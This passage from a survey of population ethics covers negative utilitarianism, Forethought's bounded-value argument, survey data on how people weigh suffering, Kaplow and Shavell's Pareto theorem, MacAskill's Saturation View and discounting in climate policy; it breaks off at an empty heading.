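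*Pessimism about the Future* argues that it is at least reasonable to think that nothing could outweigh even a single hour of torture by electric shock. An obvious difficulty is where to put the threshold. We can imagine a series of hours that runs from the pain of a hangnail to torture, each very slightly worse than the one before. Somewhere in the series, a few extra volts must turn a harm that happiness can outweigh into one that it can't. The paper replies that we can know that one man is bald and another isn't without knowing how many hairs mark the boundary. But nothing important depends on whether a borderline man counts as bald, whereas here a few extra volts are supposed to outweigh any amount of happiness.

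Another objection is that many people would rather live an immensely long and happy life, with the hour of torture scattered across it as 3,600 separate seconds, than die now. The paper answers that much of what makes torture terrible is the dread of what comes next, which isolated seconds leave out. This seems right, but it means the view is about whole episodes of torture, not amounts of pain.

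### The world-destruction objection

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Everyone who goes on living will suffer at least a little, so strict negative utilitarianism seems to favour using it. Knutsson reports in *The world destruction argument* (2019) that Ingemar Hedenius had already raised this objection to his own theory, in Swedish, in 1955. Mogensen points out that Smart's version leaves out animals, which would go on suffering after we had gone. The strict view does clearly favour an end to all creatures that can suffer.

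Some replies are practical. Life that suffers might evolve again, or humans might one day relieve the suffering of wild animals. These possibilities make it less likely that killing everyone would minimise suffering, but they don't explain why killing everyone would be wrong if it did.

Knutsson's more interesting reply is that traditional utilitarianism, the theory that we should always maximise total wellbeing, has the same problem. It implies that if 10 billion people lived in a paradise at wellbeing level 100, with no suffering, it would be right to painlessly kill them all and replace them with 10 billion people at level 101. Strict negative utilitarianism forbids this if the replacements would suffer even a little. Knutsson finds killing to increase happiness harder to defend than killing to prevent suffering, which we sometimes accept, as when a vet puts down an injured animal.

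This is a good answer to utilitarians who use Smart's objection to show that their own theory is better, but not to someone who rejects both theories because both permit mass killing. Knutsson also sets aside the non-violent version of the problem, in which the people in a near-perfect world all freely decide to have no children, to spare their descendants an occasional headache. The strict view implies that this is an improvement. Knutsson can accept that because he doesn't believe in positive wellbeing. He reports that he has never had an experience he would call better than neutral, and that even his greatest successes mainly brought relief. Anyone who thinks they have felt real joy has a reason to disagree.

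Milder views can face the objection too. If the future is long enough, somebody's life will almost certainly fall below the threshold, unless we set it so low that perhaps nobody's ever will. The common view that creating miserable people is bad but creating happy people is neutral also seems to count against having any descendants, because some will be miserable and the happy ones won't make up for it.

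Mogensen shows that this last inference fails. Suppose Ana exists at level 5. Adding Ben and Cara at level 1 each is neutral, so Ana's existing alone is not better than the three existing at levels (5, 1, 1). But (5, −1, 5) is better than (5, 1, 1), since Cara gains more than Ben loses. If Ana's existing alone were better than (5, −1, 5), it would also be better than (5, 1, 1), which is a contradiction. So adding a miserable person together with a happy one need not make things worse. Similar reasoning shows that neutral additions can also cancel out improvements, which is a problem for people who want humanity to survive.

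### A ceiling on goodness and no floor under badness

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) reaches an equally grim conclusion without giving extra weight to a moment of suffering. Its argument requires only a bounded view on which goodness has a low upper limit and badness has no limit.

1. A free, peaceful and wonderfully happy civilisation in our solar system already comes close to the ceiling. Call the ceiling 1, and extinction 0.
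2. A solar system full of beings in excruciating pain is at least as bad as the happy one is good, so it scores −1 or lower. Ten such systems are ten times as bad.
3. Humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If all of them were hells, the future would score −10²².
4. If the chance of that future is *p*, and every other future reaches the ceiling, the expected value of survival is (1 − *p*) − *p* × 10²². This is negative once *p* is greater than about one in 10²².

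Nobody can be confident that the chance is smaller than that. If we score goods and bads separately, two hellish systems among 10²² happy ones are enough to bring the total down to −1, even without the worst future.

To support the claim about badness, Forethought imagines that one hellish solar system will soon exist. We can build a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the hell begins or make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times larger is ten times as bad, we should build the technology only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. That conclusion seems at least fairly plausible.

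The figure of 10²² comes more from this proportionality than from the lack of a floor. Suppose we score *n* hellish systems at −(1 + log₁₀ *n*). Badness then has no limit, but hell in every reachable system scores only −23, and survival has positive expected value unless the chance of hell is above about 4%. But this scoring also implies that going from a billion hellish systems to ten billion makes things only 10% worse, which is hard to believe if each victim matters.

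Other ways to avoid the problem also have drawbacks. Limiting how bad an outcome can be makes extra suffering count for little, and removing the limit on how good it can be brings back fanaticism. We could ignore tiny probabilities, but this only helps if we are sure that the probability of the danger is tiny. A one-in-a-million chance of hell in a trillion star systems contributes −1,000,000 to the expected value, and people don't usually ignore one-in-a-million probabilities.

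Someone could accept every premise without concluding that humanity should end. On this view, lowering the chance of the worst future by one in 10²² is worth as much as an entire utopia. That is an overwhelming reason to make such futures less likely, but extinction is only one way to do that. Forethought presents the result as a problem for theories that set a low limit on how good the future can be, not as advice.

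### How ordinary people weigh happiness against suffering

Since so much depends on intuitions, it is useful to know how widely people share them. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. In the first, 474 Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love, while the rest felt as if they were being tortured. On average, participants said about 75% of the people would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing, or three happy people for each unhappy one. They gave almost the same answer about the share of happy time within a single life.

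Perhaps they just thought that torture is more intense than love. A second experiment, with 356 people, used a scale from −100 to +100 and varied how intense the feelings were. The last column below shows what the total view requires if "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100.

| Happiness | Suffering | Average answer | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | Just over 50% |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | Just over 50% |
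| Mild | Extreme | 82% | Just over 99% |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | Just under 1% |

These answers are hard to interpret as exchange rates. An answer of 82% means that fewer than five mildly happy people can make up for one person in the worst suffering imaginable, whereas the total view requires over a hundred. On that question, participants therefore gave suffering less weight than the total view does.

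In a third experiment, Caviola and colleagues told 278 people that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense. The average they asked for fell to about 61%, or roughly 1.5 to 1, and 37% of participants asked for no more than 50 or 51%. So the asymmetry seems to come partly from picturing suffering as more intense and partly from judging it to be worse even at equal intensity. The asymmetry vanished when 157 people considered adding one person to a world of a million neutral lives. They judged that adding a blissful person was about as good as adding a tormented one was bad.

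People show much stronger aversion to suffering when asked what they would do or accept. In a pilot for the same project, 172 people said how many happy people a new world with 10 suffering people would need before they would press a button to create it. The median answer was 1,000. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a survey of 99 people in which about 45% would not accept a minute of extreme suffering in return for any number of happy years.

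We can't infer from such results which objective is right, especially when the ratio changes from 1:1 to 100:1 depending on the question. But we can use them to correct philosophers who assume that everyone shares their intuitions. For example, most participants in Caviola and colleagues' experiments were not neutral about creating happy people, and averages of 61% or 75% are far from the 100% that strict negative utilitarianism requires. The data also matter for any procedure that has to win broad support.

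### Is humanity's future good in expectation?

*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* separates two questions that people easily confuse: how much good it takes to outweigh a given amount of bad, and how much of each the future will contain. If two people both expect ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering, but one requires three units to outweigh the suffering and the other requires a hundred, only the first should welcome the future.

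*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry found by Caviola's team to national scores from the World Happiness Report and gets a negative total for the world today. But the asymmetry is a weak basis for that calculation because the ratio varies so much with the wording of the question. The total also depends on which score we treat as neutral.

Animals make the estimate harder still. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, think that human lives are good on average, that most farmed animals' lives are bad, and that wild animals' lives may be too. They modelled a civilisation like ours spreading through space. Total welfare was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, and negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals relatively more weight.

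They are optimistic for a different reason. Future people will have far more power to get what they want, and will probably want things we would value or not mind. They are very unlikely to want exactly what we consider bad. Greater power should therefore produce more good than bad.

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) doubts that good intentions are enough to prevent suffering. Factory farming exists because people want cheap meat, not because they want animals to suffer, yet they could end it and have chosen not to. A future civilisation might treat small artificial minds the same way, using them for labour, experiments or entertainment. Anthis scored the arguments on both sides and combined his scores by several methods. The combined score was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. The scores are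 his own judgements, and he tells readers to treat them with great caution.

The main disagreement is about whether powerful people will care enough about powerless beings to prevent unintended harm to them. Past moral progress gives the optimists some support, but most of it benefited humans, who could often protest or bargain for themselves. Brauner and Grosse-Holz see little value in leaving the decision to our descendants in the hope that they will be wiser and will stop expanding if it turns out badly. They think the people in charge of the worst futures would probably be indifferent or malicious, and so would not want to stop.

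## Goods besides wellbeing: excellence, nature and variety

The total view and the views that give priority to preventing suffering all rank futures by how well the lives in them go. Many people think other things matter too, such as wilderness, great art and the variety of living things, and would regret losing them even if nobody were worse off. Welfarists think these things are worth having only if they improve somebody's life.

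### Value that benefits nobody

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody will ever see. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and the other is a heap of filth. Moore thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. He was arguing against Sidgwick, who held that beauty has no value apart from the minds that enjoy it. The example is less convincing than it seems, because imagining a landscape is a bit like looking at it, so we may be responding to a pleasure that nobody in the story can have. Moore later suggested that perhaps nothing is good in itself unless it includes some feeling.

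Richard Routley's "last man" thought experiment (1973) avoids this problem. The last human alive, who will soon die, spends his remaining time painlessly destroying every living thing he can. Routley thought this would be wrong, although no human interest is at stake. A welfarist who counts animals can partly agree, since the animals lose whatever good life they had left. So suppose only plants remain, and the man burns down the last redwood forest.

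Many people still object, but they may be judging the man's character more than the outcome. We can check by imagining that lightning starts the fire instead. If the world still seems worse without the forest, we think the forest has value of its own. The loss probably seems smaller in this version, though perhaps not zero.

Amartya Sen criticised welfarism using cases in which people gain and lose wellbeing. Suppose Ana is hungry and Ben has plenty, so Ana's wellbeing is 4 and Ben's is 10. Moving some of Ben's food to Ana would change these levels to 7 and 8. Now suppose Ana stays hungry but is a sadist, and letting her torture Ben would also change the levels to 7 and 8. A welfarist who thinks the transfer of food is an improvement has to say the same about the torture. Sen concluded that we need to know where people's wellbeing comes from as well as how much they have.

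Welfarists can reply that real torture never has such tidy effects, and that our horror at it is a sensible response to real cases. They could also refuse to count sadistic pleasure as wellbeing. But that exclusion is hard to justify without appealing to some value other than how good Ana's life is for her.

### Excellence and the best things in life

Perfectionists think that excellence is valuable whether or not anyone enjoys it. In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka argues that the good life develops the capacities central to human nature, which include physical powers and the abilities to understand the world and carry out complex plans. An objective-list theorist can accept much of this and still be a welfarist, by counting excellence among the things that make a life good for the person who lives it. The two positions differ over a composer who would be better off, all things considered,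 as a gardener, because a perfectionist may still think the world is better with the symphonies.

Perfectionists also have to combine the achievements of different people. If they add them up, enough mediocre songs outweigh all of Bach, which resembles the Repugnant Conclusion. If only the greatest achievements count, as Nietzsche sometimes seems to think, one genius matters more than everyone else.

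In *Overpopulation and the quality of life*, Parfit (1986) looked for a position between these extremes. In his imagined future Z, nobody suffers, but all anyone has is muzak and potatoes. As the world moves from A to Z, the best things in life disappear one by one. He suggested that losing one of them makes the world worse even if the change brings a larger total benefit.

Thirty years later, Parfit developed this into the Imprecise Lexical View in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016). On this view, every life worth living makes the world better, and the thousandth adds as much as the first, but no number of lives that are much less good could be better than a large population of excellent ones.

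One objection is that we can get from A to Z in many small steps that each look like an improvement, because each makes lives very slightly worse but adds far more people. Parfit replies that comparisons between very different things are imprecise. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor might be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, but being the less successful writer is clearly worse than being the more successful one. So a series of changes can make things worse overall even if no single change does. Parfit thinks that somewhere between A and Z the steps stop being improvements and are merely not for the worse, so Z can be much worse than A.

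This avoids a sharp line between excellent and mediocre lives, but it still requires that at some step, a tiny loss of quality stops even a trillion-fold increase in population from being an improvement. The view that no number of drab lives can match the excellent ones may also seem to imply that a one-in-a-billion chance of the excellent ones is better than any number of drab lives for certain. Parfit need not accept this, because he denies that these values correspond to numbers, but he would then need some other way to rank gambles.

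### Kaplow and Shavell's proof

Sen's critique, the value of unseen nature and Hurka's perfectionism all make the goodness of an outcome depend on something besides wellbeing. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) proved that anyone who judges outcomes this way will sometimes prefer one that is worse for everybody. The proof is short, and we can use the earlier example of Ana, Ben and the ancient forest to follow it.

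1. If an objective is not welfarist, there must be two outcomes in which everyone has the same wellbeing but one ranks higher. Suppose Ana has 7 and Ben has 5 whether or not the forest survives, and the outcome with the forest ranks higher.
2. Take something that both of them want more of, such as money. In the outcome without the forest, give each of them a little extra, so that they have 7.01 and 5.01.
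3. If the extra amount is small enough, it won't close the gap, so the outcome with the forest still ranks higher.
4. But Ana and Ben are both better off without the forest. By the Pareto principle, that outcome should rank higher.

For instance, if the objective adds 1 point for the forest to the sum of wellbeing, the outcome with the forest scores 13, while the one without it scores 12 at first and 12.02 after the gift. The proof uses only a weak version of Pareto, under which an outcome is better if *every* person gains.

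Step 3 assumes continuity, which means that a small enough change in the amount of money makes only a small change in the value of the outcome. Someone could reject continuity and use the forest only to break ties between outcomes that are exactly equal in wellbeing. Ana and Ben's extra hundredth of a point would then outweigh every forest on Earth. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, points out that such a view satisfies Pareto without being welfarist, so Pareto alone doesn't imply welfarism. But the view won't satisfy many people who care about forests.

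Dropping continuity also makes the ranking very sensitive to small errors. An error in the ninth decimal place of Ana's wellbeing could determine whether the forest counts at all. Woo (2018) considers the original continuity assumption problematic and proves the theorem from a weaker condition that prevents a ranking from magnifying small errors.

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment under the same title, accept that the proof is valid but say that it proves something weaker than welfarism as social choice theorists define it. The theorem concerns a single society whose members have fixed utility functions, so it allows different societies to follow different rules for reasons unrelated to wellbeing. Suppose one country maximises total wellbeing because its poor citizens gambled their money away, and another gives priority to the poor because they lost theirs in a flood. Neither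 country's ranking violates Pareto, because each depends only on wellbeing, but a non-welfarist idea about responsibility determines which ranking each country uses. Ruling this out requires further assumptions, including independence, the condition that the ranking of two options does not depend on what other options there are.

Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree, in a reply published under the same title, but think the point is irrelevant to their purpose. People who say that the punishment should fit the crime want this to count *within* their society. Given two legal systems that leave everyone equally well off, these people prefer the one with fitting punishments, so the original proof applies directly to their view.

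Chang had earlier defended giving up independence, using Sen's example of a conflict between Pareto and personal liberty. A prude and a lewd man have one copy of a scandalous book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to have to read it. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

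If people may decide what they themselves read, it is better that nobody reads the book than that the prude does, and better still that the lewd man reads it. But both of them would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so by the Pareto principle the prude reading it is better than the lewd man reading it, which makes the ranking circular.

Chang's solution is to let people waive their rights. If the lewd man can get the book, he and the prude would agree that the prude should read it instead, so the prude reading it is better than nobody reading it. If the lewd man can't get it, the prude has no reason to give up his right, and nobody reading it is better. The ranking of these two outcomes therefore depends on whether a third is possible, which Kaplow and Shavell call absurd. This dependence seems reasonable for rights, since what people would agree to depends on the alternatives.

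Chang's approach helps less with nature, because a forest has no rights to bargain with. If every human would give up the forest for a little money, the approach lets them. Someone who thinks the forest is valuable in itself should probably reject the Pareto principle instead, and say that a small gain for everyone can be too small to make up for the loss. Kaplow and Shavell have shown that holding this view requires rejecting the principle, but someone who already values the forest apart from anybody's wellbeing may find that acceptable.

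### Why standard views favour endless copies

People can care about variety even if they think that only the experiences of living beings have value. Forethought's draft on the Saturation View, which William MacAskill published in April 2026 and developed with Christian Tarsney, begins with two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead excellent lives that differ enormously. Homogeneity has the same number of people, all exact copies of the best-off person in Variety.

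Most people prefer Variety, but Pareto and anonymity together imply that Homogeneity is better. Anonymity here is slightly stronger than before, and says that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same number of lives at each level of wellbeing, even if the people are different.

1. Start with a sailor at 98, a poet at 99 and a mathematician at 100.
2. Raise the sailor and the poet to 100 without making their lives any more alike. By Pareto, this is an improvement.
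3. Replace all three with three exact copies of the mathematician, each at 100. By anonymity, this is exactly as good.

So three identical mathematicians are better than the original trio. The total view, the average view and views that favour equality all accept this reasoning. Until now it has had few practical consequences, since people can't be copied and attempts to impose uniformity on them tend to make them miserable. But a civilisation able to create digital minds could look for the mind that gets the most wellbeing from given resources and run as many copies of it as possible. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem.

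Some readers of Forethought's newsletter doubt that Homogeneity has more wellbeing. One argues that if relationships are part of a good life, a copy whose friends don't exist, or who can befriend only herself, is much worse off than the original. This is a good objection to the simplest version of the example, but it may only change what we should copy. A reader of MacAskill's later replies to comments on the Forethought draft suggests that we could copy whole communities, or an improved Earth, and doesn't find that obviously worse than a more varied universe. The intuition that variety is better seems to weaken as the copied unit gets larger.

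### Four arguments for valuing variety

MacAskill recognises that we may have practical reasons to like variety. A varied society discovers and learns more, and if we are unsure what is valuable, having many kinds of life makes it more likely that some are the right kind. Even setting these reasons aside, he thinks Homogeneity is worse, and Forethought's draft gives four arguments for this view.

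He first asks us to imagine a moment of love or insight far more wonderful than anything humans have ever felt. The same resources could produce a slightly better moment, so the civilisation repeats that one almost endlessly and nobody ever has the first. This seems a great loss. Yet each person in that future has a better experience than the one that never happens, so the argument mostly restates the intuition vividly.

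MacAskill next argues that most of us, given an immensely long life, would rather have many different wonderful experiences than repeat the best one forever, even if we could never get bored. He thinks we should treat variety across lives similarly. Philosophers such as C. I. Lewis and Richard Hare tested outcomes by imagining having to live through every life in them, and someone who had to do that would want variety.

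Another argument appeals to the value of doing something for the first time. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than its thousandth replica, and the first journey to the South Pole seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. Perhaps the first experience of a given kind is also more valuable than later ones. But a statue's originality depends on its history, and it isn't clear that a feeling is less valuable because a stranger on another planet had it earlier.

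The last argument for valuing variety is that it helps avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and fanaticism (the preference for tiny chances of enormous value). To judge this, we need to know how the view works.

### How the Saturation View works

On this view, every possible type of experience has a place on a map, with similar types close together. The value of a world is then calculated in three steps.

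1. Each good experience adds *intensity* to its own place on the map and to places nearby, in proportion to its wellbeing.
2. A curve converts the intensity at each place into *illumination*. The curve is concave and has a ceiling, so the first experiences of a type brighten the area a lot, and later ones add less and less.
3. We add up the illumination across the whole map. We do the same for bad experiences and subtract the result.

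In symbols, with *s* standing for a place on the map, the value of a world is

V = ∫ C(s) [φ(I⁺(s)) − φ(I⁻(s))] dμ(s).

Here I⁺ and I⁻ are the intensities of good and bad experience, φ is the curve, C is the most value each place can contribute, and μ measures the size of regions on the map. The total of C over the map is finite, which limits how good or bad a world can be.

On the Saturation View, copies of an experience still add value. Two people in identical bliss, for example, are almost twice as good as one. MacAskill contrasts this with the theory that two identical experiences are really one experience, so that a second copy adds nothing. The Saturation View treats a very slightly different experience much like a copy, so trivial changes don't create valuable variety.

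MacAskill illustrates the view with nine types of experience arranged in a three-by-three grid. Experiences of the eight outer types have wellbeing of at least 0.01, or at most −0.01. The central type contains everything closer to zero. An experience of an outer type spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and every adjacent cell, including diagonals. An experience of the central type affects only the central cell. The curve is φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1).

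Suppose a world has 30 units of wellbeing, all of the type at the middle of the grid's top edge. Divided equally among that cell and its five neighbours, they give each cell intensity 5 and illumination 5/6. The world's score is 6 × 5/6 = 5.0.

Now suppose the same 30 units are split equally between that type and the one at the middle of the bottom edge. Each type contributes 2.5 to each of six cells. The three cells in the middle row receive intensity from both types, so each has 5, and the other six cells have 2.5 each. The world scores 3 × 5/6 + 6 × 2.5/3.5, which is about 6.8.

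| Total wellbeing | All in one edge type | Split between opposite edge types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.286 | 0.289 |
| 30 | 5.00 | 6.79 |
| 300 | 5.88 | 8.71 |

Variety hardly matters when there is little wellbeing, and the view then behaves like the total view, but variety matters a great deal when there is a lot of wellbeing. A single edge type can never score more than 6, so 30 units of wellbeing split between two types are better than any amount of one type.

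### How it blocks the Repugnant Conclusion

In the grid, barely good experiences all belong to the central cell, so even 10¹⁰⁰ of them together score less than 1. The world with 30 units split between two types scores 6.8, and no number of barely good experiences can score higher.

Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox then fails at the equalising step. Adding people whose experiences are barely good to a varied world of excellent lives is an improvement, because it adds kinds of experience that the world lacked. But bringing everyone down to the same low level would change what their experiences are like. Everyone would have only barely good kinds of experience, and the other kinds would be lost.

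This depends on the assumption that barely good experiences can cover only a small part of the map, which MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement. Without it, the ceiling would not prevent the Repugnant Conclusion, because a billion experiences at level 0.001 in each of the nine types would push the score almost to 9.

The curve also needs a ceiling. One reader of Forethought's newsletter asks why illumination shouldn't grow logarithmically, ever more slowly but without limit. If we replace the curve with ln(1 + *x*), the world with 30 units scores 12.9, but about 400 million experiences at level 0.001 score higher even if they are all in the central cell.

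MacAskill defends confinement in two ways. First, he says that some experiences, such as creative insight or awe at something sublime, may have no barely good version, while it is hard to think of many that *only* come in a barely good version. Second, he says we may build confinement into the map because we find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant. The second defence makes the view coherent, but it also means that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is no longer much evidence for the view.

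The first defence works for experiences but less well for whole lives. A life might contain the greatest joys and almost as much agony, and be barely worth living overall. Enough such "rollercoaster" lives could light the entire map. MacAskill accepts this version of the Repugnant Conclusion and doesn't find it repugnant. People who give suffering extra weight will probably disagree.

### Who benefits from the variety?

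Elliott Thornley, commenting in Forethought's newsletter, thinks Homogeneity is obviously better. Moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better, and he asks what we could say to those who are worse off. He also cites Nick Bostrom's remark that what matters about a utopia is how good it is to live in, rather than how interesting it is to look at.

Suppose that, in the grid, Ana and Ben each have 15 units of wellbeing, of opposite edge types, for a score of 6.79. If they both switched to the same edge type and had 150 units each, the world would score only 5.88. The view would rank this outcome lower, even though both of them would be ten times better off. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem predicts this kind of violation. The full theory is much less extreme for small populations, because a type would need vastly more experiences to get close to its ceiling,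 but the same thing would happen in a large enough population.

In his response to comments on the Forethought draft, MacAskill first replies that strict Pareto also rules out any value in art or nature that isn't value for someone. That is true, but it won't persuade Thornley if he rejects those values too. MacAskill also returns to the example of a single life. A person who chooses a varied life makes some moments less happy than they could have been, but there is no real complaint to make on behalf of those moments, because the life as a whole is richer. He suggests that perhaps all beings are, morally speaking, parts of one life.

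But in an ordinary life, the same person has all the moments and benefits from their variety. If nobody lives all the lives in the universe, it is less clear who benefits from the variety among them. Utilitarians who already think the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance may not mind. Anyone else who accepts this reply must accept something at least as controversial as the value of variety.

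### Rare lives and common ones

Another reader asked whether the view favours inequality. If a billion people have similar, moderately good lives, using extra resources to make one of them a tycoon might do more good than using them to help the others. MacAskill replies that an experience's wellbeing isn't part of its type, so making someone richer adds variety only if it changes what her life is like. He says that if we hold variety fixed, inequality never makes things better.

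This isn't quite right if holding variety fixed only means that everyone keeps the same type. Suppose 100 people are at level 6 in the top edge type, and Ana alone is at level 12 in the bottom one. The grid's score is 7.94. If everyone then moves to level 6.1 without changing type, total wellbeing rises from 612 to 616.1 and inequality disappears, but the score falls to 7.45 because Ana's rare type has lost almost half its intensity. So the view can favour people with unusual experiences even when nobody's type changes. According to Forethought's draft, the view would favour eccentric people over worse-off ordinary ones if it applied to whole lives. This is MacAskill's main reason for applying it to experiences instead.

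A reader gives a more extreme case, in which nobody has ever eaten an M&M. On the Saturation View, if bliss is already common enough, giving someone the first M&M could do more good than giving any number of miserable people blissful lives. For example, with 6 million units of bliss in one edge type, losing half of it lowers the score by 0.000006, while adding one new experience worth 0.01, of the opposite edge type, raises it by 0.005. The tiny new pleasure therefore matters hundreds of times more than 3 million units of familiar bliss.

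MacAskill answers such cases by making the curve nearly straight for a long way. We could replace *x*/(*x* + 1) with *x*/(1 + *x*¹⁰)^(1/10), which stays within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line until halfway to the ceiling. He also suggests that reaching the halfway point might take trillions of trillions of trillions of near-copies. A reader with an identical twin jokingly asked whether he now matters less than other people. On this curve, he would matter almost exactly as much.

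The later the curve flattens, however, the weaker the view's case against monoculture. If it takes 10³⁶ near-copies to get halfway to the curve's limit, making everyone identical would lose almost no value if humanity has only the 10¹⁴ descendants of the Earth-bound estimate, but would lose nearly all the achievable value if there are 10⁴⁵ digital minds.

### Distant aliens and infinite worlds

The view violates separability, so the value of helping someone here can depend on what is happening in distant galaxies, about which we know almost nothing. MacAskill thinks the preference for variety makes this unavoidable, because variety depends on how lives compare with one another. He limits the damage by assuming that each experience lights only a tiny part of the map. If two populations light entirely separate parts, their combined value is the sum of their values. Neither aliens unlike us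 nor the ancient Egyptians would then affect our choices.

Aliens much like us could still matter if there were enough of them. MacAskill doesn't find this strange. He thinks that if trillions of exact replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, that would be a good reason to create something new. But his example is about which new society to create. It would be harder to accept that relieving an existing person's pain matters less because others have felt the same relief.

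The Saturation View faces a more serious problem if the universe is infinite and varied enough to contain every possible experience infinitely many times. Every type of experience would then already contribute all the value it could, so nothing we did could make the world better or worse. Most theories that add up value have trouble with infinite sums, but the total view can at least count a local kindness as a local gain. On the Saturation View, even the local value of that kindness depends on what already exists elsewhere. MacAskill admits that we may well live in such a universe.

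One solution is to measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals that are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Adding another good experience then still makes a fully lit world infinitesimally better. This improvement would break ties, but any ordinary difference in value would outweigh it. If we think there is some chance that the universe is finite, we would choose almost entirely by what would be best if it is finite. That may not be very troubling, because we would act much as we would have anyway.

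### Varied tortures and cheap suffering

If variety makes good worlds better, it may make bad worlds worse. MacAskill compares a hell in which everyone suffers a different torture with one in which everyone suffers the worst of those tortures. He leans towards thinking the varied hell is worse, even though all but one of its inhabitants suffer less than they would in the uniform one. Many of his readers find this implausible. In his response to comments on the Forethought draft, he says one could avoid this conclusion by treating all bad experiences as a single type, so that only the amount of suffering counts.

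That fixes the comparison between the hells, but extra suffering in a terrible enough world still counts for very little, as it does on every theory that limits how bad things can get. MacAskill calls this "cheap suffering" and considers it part of the strongest argument against his view. Parfit had already rejected such theories for this reason, insisting that "the badness of more such suffering would never decline." He also thought it implausible to apply diminishing value to good lives alone.

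MacAskill considers leaving suffering without a limit, but that brings back fanaticism. He could instead keep the limit for suffering but place it much further from zero than the limit for happiness. Then some amount of varied suffering would be too bad for any happiness to outweigh, which brings the view close to the threshold views about torture. He suspects that every theory has terrible implications for such worlds. That may be true, but it weakens the claim that the Saturation View avoids fanaticism with less serious drawbacks than its rivals.

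### Does the map just reflect its makers' intuitions?

Someone has to decide how the map looks, including whether a sailor's life is closer to a monk's or to a mathematician's. MacAskill says we can treat the distances, the sizes of regions and the curve as mathematical devices chosen to give plausible results. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that a theorist who draws the map to match his own intuitions will find that it supports them.

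MacAskill's view has more adjustable parts than most moral theories, though all of them are tested against intuitions to some extent and he gives independent reasons for the concave curve. One reader of Forethought's newsletter imagines a "master of all trades" who enjoys love, scholarship, art and sport. If the map is coarse, copies of this life may cover most of what matters. If it is very fine, every slightly odd specialist adds something new, and we seem to be collecting permutations. Until someone specifies how fine the map should be, people who accept the theory can disagree about which futures it implies are best.

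Cosmos Institute prefers John Stuart Mill's account of variety. People differ, and nobody knows in advance which ways of life will suit them, so people in a free society find out through what Mill called "experiments in living". On this account, variety will come about anyway as people develop in their own directions, so we shouldn't aim at it.

MacAskill is less confident that it will. If future beings each sought the best life for themselves, they might all choose the same one, even if they would all prefer a varied world. Variety would then be a public good, like clean air, and to get it they would have to agree that some of them would live differently.

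## Discounting future wellbeing in climate policy

Climate policy is a case where governments have relied on an explicit objective covering many generations. Cutting emissions costs money now and prevents damage for centuries, so economists need some way to compare the two. Most of them rank policies by a discounted sum of utilities, which resembles the total view except that wellbeing counts for less the later it comes:

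W = u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1 + δ) + u(c₂)/(1 + δ)² + …

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are the average person's consumption in each year, and u(c) is the wellbeing she gets from it. If the population changes, economists usually multiply each term by the number of people alive. The rate of pure time preference, δ, determines how much less wellbeing counts for each year it is delayed. If δ is 1.5%, one person's suffering today outweighs the same suffering for 1,700 people in 500 years.

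### The Ramsey rule

Officials rarely calculate W. They estimate costs and benefits in money and then apply a discount rate, *r*, which makes £1 in *t* years worth £1/(1 + *r*)ᵗ today. The Ramsey rule derives this rate from the objective. It is named after Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 worked out how much a nation should save and who thought pure time preference ethically indefensible.

Even without pure time preference, we might discount money because future people will probably be richer than us and so benefit less from an extra pound. The number η (eta) measures how quickly this benefit falls as consumption rises. The benefit is proportional to 1/c^η, where c is consumption. If η is 1, someone with twice your consumption gets half as much wellbeing from an extra pound as you do, and if η is 2, they get a quarter as much.

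1. We give up £1 of consumption this year, which costs 1/c₀^η in wellbeing.
2. We invest the pound and get back £(1 + *r*) next year. Consumption has grown at rate *g* by then, so c₁ = (1 + *g*)c₀. The money adds (1 + *r*)/c₁^η to next year's wellbeing, which we divide by 1 + δ because it comes a year later.
3. The sacrifice is just worth making if the gain equals the loss. This requires 1 + *r* = (1 + δ)(1 + *g*)^η.
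4. When the percentages are small, this is very nearly *r* = δ + η*g*.

The discount rate is the rate of pure time preference, δ, plus η times the growth rate. If δ is 0.5%, η is 1 and growth is 2%, this rule gives 2.5%, and the exact formula gives 2.51%.

The rule discounts goods, which we can discount heavily without discounting wellbeing at all. Health shows the difference between the two. HM Treasury's guidance *Discounting* (February 2026), which the British government has since revised, set a discount rate of 3.5% for most benefits but only 1.5% for health benefits. The Treasury left η*g*, the other 2%, out of the health rate because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable to people as they get richer.

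The derivation also works only for small changes. If η is 2, one person losing half their consumption is about twice as bad as fifty people who start at the same level each losing 1%. So we have to evaluate a catastrophe using W directly, rather than by adding up its discounted monetary costs.

### Stern against Nordhaus

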